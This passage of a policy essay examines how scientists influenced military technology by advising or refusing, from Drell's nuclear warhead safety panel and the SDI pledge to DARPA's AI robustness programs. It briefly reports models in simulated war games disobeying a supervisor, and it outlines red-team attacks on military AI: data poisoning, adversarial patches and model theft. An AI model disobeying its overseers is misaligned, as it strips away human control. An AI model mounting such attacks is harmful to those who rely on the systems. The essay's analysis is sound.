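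Outside experts found that some warheads posed a greater risk of an accidental nuclear explosion than previously believed. The public version of their findings did not name the warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, a commentary by the physicist Frank von Hippel, suggests that new three-dimensional computer calculations had revealed the problem and that it affected nuclear artillery shells.

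The panel also questioned the safety of the Navy's newest missile, the Trident II. Its warheads used the conventional explosive and sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose fuel could itself detonate. If a crew had an accident while loading a missile onto a submarine, the motor might explode and set off the warheads' explosive. The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 to get the longest possible range with eight warheads. Using the insensitive explosive would have meant giving up about 10% of the range, one warhead, or some of each warhead's yield. A safer motor fuel would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

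Much of the panel's criticism concerned the review process. An officer from the service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing safety groups, and most members usually reported to that service. The panel wanted each weapon to have a separate "red team" that included nobody from the design team and had the right to take disputes as high as the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted officials to require proof that a weapon was safe instead of being "satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe."

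### What changed after the Drell report

The best account of the results is *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) by Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories. Mello concluded that weapon retirements and changes in handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns within five years.

| The panel's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put modern electrical safety in every weapon | The military retired the older weapons that lacked it |
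| Put insensitive explosive and fire-resistant plutonium casings in all weapons carried by aircraft | The Pentagon declined to do this throughout, but took bombers off alert in 1991 |
| Review the Trident II and consider a redesign | The Navy kept the design but stopped loading missiles with their warheads attached |
| Create a joint committee to advise both secretaries on safety | A committee of this kind existed by 2000 |

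A Federal Register notice, *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000), documents the committee. Some of the panel's technical standards also lasted. When engineers fitted a different warhead to the Minuteman III missile in 2005, Sandia National Laboratories noted that the new combination had the safety features the panel had outlined.

The change in how the Navy loaded Tridents is probably the panel's clearest achievement. It quickly and cheaply removed the danger of a warhead exploding at the dock, about which Drell later said there was "no worry" left. The other changes were due in large part to the end of the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert as part of a broad reduction in nuclear forces, and might well have done so without the panel. The Pentagon turned down the most expensive proposals. In 1993 a senior official told Congress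 that putting insensitive explosive in the Trident II's warhead would not be worth the cost of more than $3 billion.

This case supports the premise about influence because all three physicists had long experience inside the system, and Foster had run a laboratory that designed warheads. Someone who had refused all weapons work since 1960 would have been very unlikely to get the job, or to understand the secret briefings as quickly. Foster, who told Drell's biographers that he had come from a different perspective, thought the study had "the necessary impact" (Jaffe and Jeanloz 2018, *Sidney D. Drell*).

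But Peurifoy had even better access, and for years it did little to make the weapons already in service safer. According to a tribute to Peurifoy from Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), getting rid of the last of the weapons he considered unsafe took twelve years, briefings for more than 5,000 people, two high-level scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé. A presidential task group had complained in 1985 that the government knew how to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. As with the Patriot missile, experts with access to secret information needed help from people who could put public pressure on the military.

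Peurifoy's refusal to approve weapons also complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. It worked, but only because he held a job in which his approval mattered.

The panel's advice was also open to dispute. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, recommended that the military stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and move alert bombers away from busy runways. The panel instead called for research into new warheads, such as ones that kept the plutonium apart from the explosive until just before use. Kidder thought this would require a great many nuclear tests. Von Hippel points out that warhead safety had just become the weapons laboratories' main argument against a test ban. The panel therefore risked helping the laboratories to keep designing weapons, whatever its members intended. Drell later argued, with Peurifoy, that under a test ban the government should not change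 the nuclear parts of its warheads.

### JASON, a group that chooses its own members

Drell had been advising the government since 1960, when Townes recruited him to a new group of academics called JASON. Its members keep their university jobs and spend part of each summer studying technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. Most have security clearances, so their work is a form of cleared review, although JASON also writes public reports. The agencies choose the questions and pay for the studies, but JASON chooses its own members, so an official who wants a particular answer can't fill the group with people who will give it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many other advisory panels lack this protection.

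JASON has sometimes affected major decisions. In 1994 and 1995, Drell led studies that found the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. The studies gave the government technical support for signing, in 1996, a treaty banning all nuclear tests, though the Senate refused to ratify it.

JASON's work during the Vietnam War is a much less encouraging example. In 1966 members of the group proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and supplies moving into South Vietnam. Some hoped it would replace the bombing of the North. The military built a version of the sensor network and used it to find targets for air strikes in Laos, while the bombing of the North went on. Drell knew that advice could turn out this way. "The laws of physics are fixed. The laws of politics change," he said, and he compared advising a government to "supping with the Devil".

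JASON examined AI for the Pentagon in a 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It warned that deep neural networks, the models behind most of the recent progress in AI, were immature in the qualities engineers expect of a weapon. Engineers could not easily verify that a network would work, find the cause when it failed, or protect it from deliberate attack. The report recommended that the Pentagon fund basic research on these weaknesses. It showed much less foresight about general-purpose AI, which it treated as a small field that had attracted more attention than its results deserved.

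JASON's warning about reliability was right, but its effect is hard to trace. Academic researchers had been publishing ways to fool neural networks since 2013, so the Pentagon could have learned about that weakness without JASON. Any good computer science department could have written much of the public report, though a group with security clearances could add knowledge of how the military planned to use the models.

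Two years later, the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract and offered it one for a single study instead. The decision became public when a congressman raised it at a hearing in April 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency then gave JASON a contract that ran until the end of January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). In December 2019, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported.

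JASON has survived since then. In May 2026 Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support office, was looking for an organization to manage the group of about 70 scholars after its contract expired in August. By contrast, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *National Nuclear Security Administration Panel Dismissed* (2003) describes an outside technical committee for the nuclear security agency that lasted only from 2001 to June 2003. An adviser whose client can end the contract has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. JASON's members risk less than most because they have other jobs, but the group still needs a sponsor for access to classified information.

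### Safety research with Pentagon money

The Pentagon also pays outside researchers to find and fix weaknesses in AI. In 2019, its research agency, DARPA, began a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. For example, a printed patch with the right pattern can make image-recognition software fail to detect a truck in a photograph. Researchers had published many defenses against such attacks, but others soon broke them. GARD therefore funded better ways to test defenses as well as new defenses.

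Much of this work was open to anyone, including researchers who would never accept military money. In 2021 GARD's researchers released a virtual testing platform called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defenses from IBM, and a set of more than 1,000 photographs of adversarial patches in real places. GARD didn't produce a general defense, and nobody else has either, but it made weak defenses easier to expose.

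In 2024, as GARD was ending, DARPA said it was passing tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. This is the best sign that the military uses them. There appears to be no public example of the military changing or rejecting a weapon because of them.

DARPA's SABER program, which began in 2025, works with systems closer to the battlefield. It aims to create a team that attacks the AI in military ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. The team is supposed to try corrupting the training data, fooling the sensors with patches, and stealing the model. This is close to what Drell's panel meant by a red team. DARPA started SABER because the military had no established way to assess how vulnerable deployed AI was to such attacks, which suggests that GARD's tools had not yet become part of routine testing. SABER's findings about particular weapons will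 presumably be secret.

DARPA's most direct appeal to people who worry about advanced AI came in early 2026, when the company AE Studio used DARPA money to invite alignment researchers to join a project called AICRAFT. These researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. AE Studio planned to choose six with risky ideas and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. The most promising project might get another three months. Each researcher would work about two hours a week and receive $1,000, so the six would contribute about 24 hours in total.

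The organizers argued that alignment researchers and the military want some of the same things, because an army cannot depend on a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. A critic of the project replied that AI aligned with a military also needs firm principles of its own, such as respect for the law. A defender answered that a boycott would only leave the Pentagon with worse-aligned AI.

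The critic and the defender were talking about different parts of safety. A model that does exactly what its commander intends will make fewer errors, but it will also carry out an unlawful order more reliably. This is a practical worry because the Pentagon wants models that seldom refuse a request. Still, research on hidden goals could prevent accidents that no commander wants, and researchers could also apply it to civilian models if they are free to publish it. AICRAFT is much too small to show whether alignment researchers can influence the Pentagon.

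### The principles of 2019

Outside experts have had their most visible success in writing ethical principles for military AI. The Defense Innovation Board began work on a set in the summer of 2018, soon after Google announced that it would leave Project Maven. The board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It held public meetings, consulted academics and critics, and published its proposal in October 2019. The timing suggests that refusal may have made the Pentagon more eager for advice, although it had other reasons to want principles.

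The board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Among other things, this meant that people should remain responsible for how they use AI, developers should try to avoid unintended bias, and experts should be able to understand how a system was built. It also meant that testers should check that a system is safe for a well-defined use, and that people should be able to shut it down if it misbehaves.

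The Pentagon adopted all five principles in February 2020, with edits. The board had wanted people or automatic mechanisms to be able to disengage a system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon shortened this to "unintended behavior", which still covers escalation but gives engineers no explicit instruction to look for it.

The principles gained some official force through the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with them. But the principles call for AI to be "reliable" without specifying how many errors are too many, and they give outsiders no right to check. Officials have also admitted to congressional auditors that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The board's experts changed the Pentagon's policy, but their effect on its weapons is much less clear.

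### The charge that AI companies lower the standard

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods of their own, and that the military is adopting these methods. If they are right, participation by the wrong experts can make weapons less safe, which is a more serious problem than the worry discussed so far, that experts who take part will have no effect.

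Khlaaf and West start with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West say that nobody has made this decision for AI. Companies have filled the gap, justifying looser limits by appealing to a race with China and to speculative catastrophes.

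Khlaaf and West then examine three terms whose meaning has shifted, including "safety" and "safety case". Safety engineers use "safety" to mean that a particular system does not cause unacceptable harm where people use it. AI companies often use the word for a model's general capabilities or its alignment. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment. They object that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set targets or reduce risk, when a safety case should show that a system meets a limit that has already been set.

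In AI, the third term, "red-teaming", usually means trying to provoke a general-purpose model into giving harmful answers, then adjusting the model. This reveals little about how the model would perform as part of a specific weapon. Khlaaf and West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Unlike the red teams at AI companies, those that Drell's panel proposed would each have examined one weapon, including how crews handled it.

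The older approach can set demanding numerical limits. On a common engineering scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a protective system at the lowest level may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases in which it is needed. At the highest level, it may fail in no more than 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A filter that stopped 95% of a targeting program's proposals to strike civilians would reach only the lowest level.

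Their main example from the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defense. They say that it tested capabilities instead of following established military practice, and that it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

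Khlaaf and West's criticism of the testing methods is convincing. A good score on a general test is poor evidence that a model is safe to use for targeting, and a company that sells the model should not decide how many deaths are acceptable. Their claim that AI companies' involvement weakened the tests has less support. They rely mostly on company and government documents, and they don't identify a weapon that passed a weak test, failed in use, and would have failed a traditional test. The Pentagon also has its own reasons to want AI quickly, so officials might have adopted equally weak tests from another supplier if companies such as Anthropic had never worked for it.

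Khlaaf and West also go too far in treating concern about a model's own behavior as mostly speculative. Some models in Xu and colleagues' simulated war games disobeyed a supervisor, and a safety engineer would want to know that.

Their paper supports bringing in different participants more than it supports refusal. It calls for traditional safety engineering, which someone with access to the actual system has to carry out. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants may have more to offer here than the machine learning researchers who dominate the debate about refusing.

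### "Basic" research and money with conditions

Another objection applies even to open research like GARD. In a 2024 study of Pentagon grant solicitations, Widder and two colleagues argue that the label "basic research" shelters academics from moral questions about how the military will use their work. They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a solicitation praises the progress of military AI, admits that one difficulty remains, and offers money to solve it. The Pentagon thus treats each weakness it admits as a reason to invest more rather than stop.

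Safety research fits this pattern uncomfortably well. If a neural network is easy to fool, one could reasonably conclude that the military should not put it in a weapon. A program to make networks harder to fool rests on the assumption that the military will eventually use them. AICRAFT has been defended as basic science, in the same budget category as grants from civilian science agencies, but Widder and colleagues distrust that kind of distinction.

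Solicitations are limited evidence because they show what the Pentagon hoped to get, but not what researchers did with the money or whether they would have studied something else without it. Some would presumably have worked on robustness anyway, since self-driving cars need it too, and the Pentagon could have used their published results for free. The objection is strongest where military money changes which questions researchers ask. For example, a researcher funded to defend a targeting model is less likely to ask whether the military should have one.

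In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, because leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. They would still accept military money for research under rules, with more openness about who pays for the work and what it is for. In 2025 they proposed stricter oversight of weapons, which would add to those rules.

This position keeps technical experts involved and recognizes that armies benefit from more than weapons research, but it is hard to enforce. MIT's attempt to police its missile guidance laboratory lasted less than a year. A university that depends on Pentagon grants may also hesitate to enforce rules that would cost it money. Disclosure is easier to enforce than limits on content, since a conference can require authors to name their funders.

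### The office that must act on the findings

A researcher who finds a fault in a military model needs someone inside the government to test the actual weapon and report the result. For major American programs, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the officials who buy the weapons.

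In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Testing did not stop, because the armed services run their own trials. But the services also want the weapons, a conflict of interest that Drell's panel had criticized in 1990.

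The cuts are especially risky for AI. A missile that passes its trials will behave much the same next year, but a model can change with every software update and may fail in places where nobody tested it. Someone has to decide which changes require a new trial and notice when a military service has chosen test conditions that are too easy. The White House's June 2026 order to remove barriers to rapid deployment has almost certainly added to that work. The office exists by law, so Congress can stop a defense secretary from abolishing it, but its staff of 46 can closely examine only a limited number of weapons.

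## Physicists who refused: Göttingen in 1957 and missile defense in the 1980s

Sidney Drell and his colleagues made nuclear weapons somewhat safer by agreeing to advise the government. Other physicists publicly refused to work on weapons. In 1957, eighteen West German scientists announced that they would have nothing to do with atomic bombs. In 1985, American physicists began signing a pledge not to take money from President Reagan's missile defense program. West Germany never acquired its own bomb and the United States never built the defense system Reagan wanted, so both cases appear at first to be examples of restraint.

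### What the Göttingen physicists refused

In the spring of 1957, NATO was preparing a strategy that called for the early use of nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. The United States planned to give its troops in West Germany more short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. According to Sachse (2016), in *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences*, the West German government saw a chance to arm its new army with them too and become a more equal member of the alliance. A group of nuclear physicists tried and failed to talk the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the plan. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then publicly likened tactical nuclear weapons to artillery.

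On April 12 the country's main newspapers published the physicists' reply. Its main author was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, according to the University of Göttingen. The signers included four Nobel laureates, among them Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission. They explained in the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957) that one tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and they wanted West Germany to give up nuclear weapons altogether. They said that none of them would "take part in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", but promised to keep working on civilian nuclear energy.

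Adenauer met his critics and agreed with them on a joint statement that softened their protest. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, finds that Adenauer conceded very little. He promised not to acquire nuclear weapons for a few months, during which he had no decision to make about them. Soon afterward he went to Washington to press West Germany's claim to the weapons. His party won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 it passed a resolution in parliament to equip the army with "the most modern weapons", which opened the way to nuclear ones.

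Meanwhile, West German officials were secretly negotiating with France and Italy to build atomic bombs together, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in the summer of 1958. By 1963 the West German army had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which it could fire only if both governments agreed. Lorenz considers this fairly close to what Adenauer and Strauss had wanted all along.

### Why West Germany did not get its own bomb

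Lorenz concludes that the declaration influenced the West German government's actions for a few months at most. West Germany's allies, above all the United States, did not want it to control nuclear weapons, and it could not get them without their consent. Sachse also gives the allies' reservations more weight than the scientists' objections. Admirers of the declaration have therefore given it far too much credit. For example, a 1988 article in *Science and the Military*, an issue of the American activist magazine Science for the People, claimed that the protest "completely killed the program".

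The physicists had little bargaining power because the government hardly needed the work they refused to do. Adenauer had already renounced making nuclear weapons and mostly wanted to obtain American ones. The joint project with France and Italy might eventually have needed German physicists, but it ended before anyone could find out whether their refusal would slow it down.

Their support for civilian nuclear energy also weakened the refusal. One signer, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that every uranium power plant was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, and that no government would leave the plutonium alone in a crisis. The physicists were refusing to build a bomb while helping to create an industry that could supply the plutonium for one. AI researchers who turn down defense grants but publish methods that armies can use are in much the same position.

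The declaration had a larger effect on public debate. Lorenz reports that three opposition parties took up its cause in the 1957 election campaign, and that Adenauer was worried enough to suggest that his cabinet go along with some of his critics' demands for the time being. Albert Schweitzer, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom many conservative voters admired, issued his own warning later that April. But most voters feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear weapons, and Adenauer won the election despite opposition from some of the country's most famous scientists.

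### Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on shooting down Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. A long-range missile is most vulnerable during its boost phase, while its rocket motors are burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The Soviet launch sites were too far away for ordinary weapons to reach a missile in those few minutes, so researchers studied lasers and particle beams, which travel at or near the speed of light. Other weapons would attack the warheads that got through.

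The administration planned to spend $26 billion on missile defense over five years. In 1984 the SDI office set up a branch, led by the astrophysicist James Ionson, to involve universities and small businesses. In March 1985 he briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions, and about 3,000 inquiries soon arrived.

Ionson said that universities' participation would give SDI "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to pay for it, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, replied that nobody should treat SDI research at MIT as an endorsement by the university.

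### The pledge

The graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and the postdoctoral researcher David Wright began collecting signatures against SDI at Cornell in the spring of 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the two drives merged. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society, which has published part of the text. They argued that taking the money would lend a university's name to a dubious program when its managers wanted prestige to impress Congress.

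By the end of that September, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationwide by May 13, 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Science for the People put the final American total at over 7,000, including 57% of the faculty at the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

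Simon Worden, an assistant to the director of the SDI office, pointed out that the signers were a small share of the country's scientists and engineers, and that very little SDI work was basic research. In October 1987 a spokesman said the pledge had had "absolutely no impact".

This seems to have been right about money and staff. SDI paid universities $24 million in 1985, $133 million in 1986 and $101 million in 1987, in 1982 dollars, according to Science for the People. In fiscal 1988 Ionson's branch had $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts and 2,200 researchers and students, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988). About half of the contracts were with universities. With fewer than 300 university contracts to fill, the program could easily find enough scientists among the thousands who had not signed.

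Many signers would never have applied for SDI money anyway, and researchers with the most useful skills were often willing to take it. In November 1985, Physics Today reported a Cornell engineering professor's estimate that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty there were interested in SDI contracts, especially those who worked on particle beams and microwaves. Some had no great interest in missile defense. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used the money for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

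The pledge may have affected who did the work. Ionson had orders to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, but after many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." If he meant it, the refusals had left the program with somewhat less able scientists. There is no good evidence that the research got worse as a result.

Universities won one useful concession. Ionson announced that SDI research on campus would be unclassified and free of publication restrictions, so it could still be openly reviewed. He was trying to calm a wider dispute with universities, including the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford, so the scientists' pledge to refuse SDI funding was only part of the reason for the concession.

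The Pentagon could also put pressure on its critics. Donald Hicks, a senior official, told a Senate committee that he did not want to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressing colleagues to refuse its money. At Cornell, some opponents wanted to ban SDI research from campus but gave up the idea. The university's vice president for research thought they had realized that judging projects on political and moral grounds would be very hard to administer and would set a dangerous precedent.

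### Criticism without refusal

The American Physical Society's ethics discussion of the case, *Interface with the Public*, points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so quietly. It concludes that a key purpose of the pledge was to tell Congress and the public where scientists stood. The effect of the refusal is therefore hard to separate from that of the criticism that came with it.

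Other scientists criticized SDI without refusing anything. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985) reported that more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, called for an end to the effort in May 1985, a few weeks before the pledge began to spread. Researchers at government and industrial laboratories then wrote their own letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and over 2,100 of them signed it. They didn't pledge to refuse the money, because people in such jobs seldom choose who pays for their work and might have had to resign.

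That letter was closer to most physicists' views than the pledge was. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favored basic laboratory research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for the survey, but a polling company carried it out, and the sample was much more representative than the signers of any petition.

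### Parnas and the software nobody could test

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had no objection to military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In 1985 the SDI office put him on a nine-member panel on the computers that would run the defense, which paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on June 28 and sent the office short essays explaining why the software could never be trustworthy. A scientific magazine and then a computing journal published them.

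*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts with the difference between software and most other engineering. In an electrical circuit or a mechanical device that varies smoothly, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some conditions and safely infer what happens between them. Software can behave completely differently after a tiny change, and it has too many possible states to test one by one. A program whose behavior depended on just 60 yes-or-no conditions would have 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or more than a quintillion, and checking a million per second would take about 36,500 years.

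Programmers cope by dividing software into small parts, testing it under realistic conditions, and fixing it in use. Parnas argued that SDI would rule out much of this:

- The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack.
- The attack might destroy any part of the network, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and computers would still be working.
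- Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, so the first realistic test would be the war itself.
- The war would be over too quickly for anyone to find and repair a fault.

The program would also be larger than any before it, and its many parts would keep changing independently. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to be confident that the program would work, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. He repeated this argument to a congressional committee that December.

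The SDI office had appointed another group, the Eastport Study Group, to look at the problem. The group's *Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that suitable computers and software were feasible. A common proposal was to spread the work among many small computers on satellites and on the ground. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* that if one part then failed, the rest would keep working.

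Spreading out the work would help if a satellite broke down or the enemy destroyed it, but much less if every computer shared the same mistake, such as a wrong assumption about what a Soviet decoy looks like. Parnas had also warned that software gets harder to build as it gains more parts that must work together.

A better reply came from Worden, who complained that physicists wrongly believed SDI aimed for a perfect defense, when its goal was to find a better way to deter war. A shield that stopped only some warheads might still make an attacker hesitate, and it could tolerate more software errors. Parnas's argument was very strong against the shield Reagan had described, but weaker against this more modest goal.

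The Patriot battery that failed at Dhahran six years later was a much simpler missile defense, and a software fault still disabled it. AI targeting software has some of the problems Parnas listed, since an enemy can change what its vehicles look like. But an army can test such software in small operations and correct it, which was impossible for a defense against a nuclear attack.

Parnas combined refusal with criticism unusually well. He wrote that his departure would not stop SDI, but that there would be no program if everyone who understood the problem refused to take part. Few followed him, but he made his reasons public, so anyone could check them. People also listened because his background meant nobody could dismiss him as an opponent of all weapons research.

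The program also lost some honest judgment when people left. In October 1985 Roy Woodruff resigned as an associate director at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where he had managed research on an X-ray laser. He resigned over what he called "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" about the laser that two colleagues had made to senior officials. Those who think refusal backfires worry that it removes people like Woodruff, who cared about accurate reporting and knew the secret results.

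### The 1987 study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society took a different approach from the pledge. In November 1984 it decided to set up a group to study the lasers and particle beams that SDI might use. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the group, and at least one member worked for the Air Force's weapons laboratory. This was a form of cleared review, because the members had access to secret material, but the society wanted a report that anyone could read. The government checked the text before publication, and according to Physics Today (1987), the only significant loss was some detail about how an attacker could defeat the weapons.

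Much of the group's report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987), concerned brightness, which measures how well a weapon can concentrate its power on a distant target. For a laser with power *P*, wavelength *λ* and a mirror of diameter *D*, the spot at distance *R* is roughly *λR*/*D* wide. The power that reaches each unit of area is therefore about

*P* × *D*² ÷ (*λ*² × *R*²).

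Suppose a 10-megawatt laser with a 10-meter mirror and a wavelength of 3 micrometers fires at a missile 2,000 kilometers away. The beam makes a spot about 0.6 meters wide on the missile and delivers about 2,800 watts to each square centimeter. If the missile's skin fails after absorbing 10,000 joules per square centimeter, the laser must hold its aim for 3.6 seconds. A laser one-thousandth as bright would need an hour, and the missile would reach its target before then.

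Beam weapons had to improve by a factor of between 100 and more than a million before they would perform acceptably, according to The Scientist's *APS*, which printed excerpts from the report. The group concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know," Patel told reporters.

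Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, soon published a 70-page paper arguing that the report was inconsistent and too pessimistic. More than 50 members of Congress asked him to answer the society's objections to his paper. The argument was still going on that November, when *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) set out both sides. Access to classified information made the report much harder to dismiss than a petition, though it did not settle the argument.

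The report also fits awkwardly with the pledge. According to the report, only years of research could show whether beam weapons would work, and the signers refused to do that research. A supporter of SDI could have quoted the report to argue for more funding, but it was much more damaging to the case for starting to build a shield soon.

### What slowed the program

SDI's budget grew, but much more slowly than Reagan wanted. The program spent $980 million in 1983, and he asked for $5.7 billion for 1988. Ionson's branch received 3% of the total, so its $108 million for 1988 implies a total of about $3.6 billion. Congress therefore refused more than a third of the request but still provided over three times as much as in 1983.

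Nobody can say how much of that cut the scientists caused. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the pledge had added to a long series of warnings, but that they couldn't measure its effect. The magazine supported the pledge, so if anything it would probably exaggerate that effect. Even Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official and supporter of SDI, said the program was in trouble in Congress.

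Some of the most useful warnings came from scientists who had stayed in the program. A report by Senators J. Bennett Johnston and William Proxmire, based on interviews with more than 60 SDI scientists, found that an early version of the shield would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. The physical society's study also supported skeptics in Congress, but it can't have started the cuts, because three months before its release, Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) already described SDI as limited by what the country could afford and what was politically possible.

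Scientists' refusal to work on SDI probably mattered least. The SDI office found enough researchers, and there is no sign that the pledge delayed any weapon. Public criticism mattered more because it made members of Congress doubt the administration's promises, and the pledge added to that criticism by showing that thousands of scientists cared enough to give up money. Reviewers and insiders then gave Congress detailed reasons to go slowly. Congress made the cuts, but no budget could have produced a working shield in the 1980s if the technology was as far behind as the American Physical Society's study found.

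The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the threat that Reagan's shield was meant to stop. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and prioritized defenses against shorter-range missiles. Research on defenses against long-range missiles continued, and in 1997 the Pentagon ran the test that led to Theodore Postol's complaint against Lincoln Laboratory.

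## Biologists and the ban on biological weapons

The physicists' pledges hardly slowed missile defense. Biology looks like a better case for restraint, because the stigma against germ weapons is very strong. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing the treaty, so people who fear that rejecting weapons research drives it into secrecy can cite the same history.

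### Microbiologists at Fort Detrick

Leading American microbiologists helped create the US germ weapons program. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes how scientists at the National Academy of Sciences began secretly advising the military in the fall of 1941. In 1943 the Army set up a laboratory at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick) in Maryland, and prominent microbiologists helped run it. One of its first big jobs was learning to grow anthrax bacteria by the ton for British cluster bombs.

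Weapons research at Detrick was dangerous. In September 1944 a tank of anthrax overflowed near a storm drain that led toward the homes and dairy farms of Frederick, Maryland. Three researchers stopped the spill with a dirt dam. Over the quarter century of weapons research, the laboratory identified 456 infections among people who worked there, three of them fatal.

Detrick's Safety Division at first tried to keep germs inside the camp mainly to keep the camp's purpose secret. It later developed a system of containment equipment and procedures, which civilian laboratories were adopting by the 1970s. Vogel traces this spread to the links between Detrick and civilian microbiologists. A complete boycott of Detrick would probably have slowed the spread.

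Defensive research was hard to separate from weapons research. To develop vaccines and antidotes during the war, scientists first had to purify germs and toxins, which made them more potent. This troubled the biologist Salvador Luria, among others, according to the National Library of Medicine. After the war, Luria campaigned for a ban on secret research of this kind.

### The society's advisory committee

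In 1955 the armed forces asked microbiologists' main professional society, now the American Society for Microbiology, to form a committee to advise the Army on germ warfare. According to the *Newsletter* of the society's Northern California Branch (1967), committee members needed security clearances and met once or twice a year. The society's president usually consulted the technical director of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick before appointing anyone. The committee was a weak form of cleared review because the laboratory had a say in who advised it.

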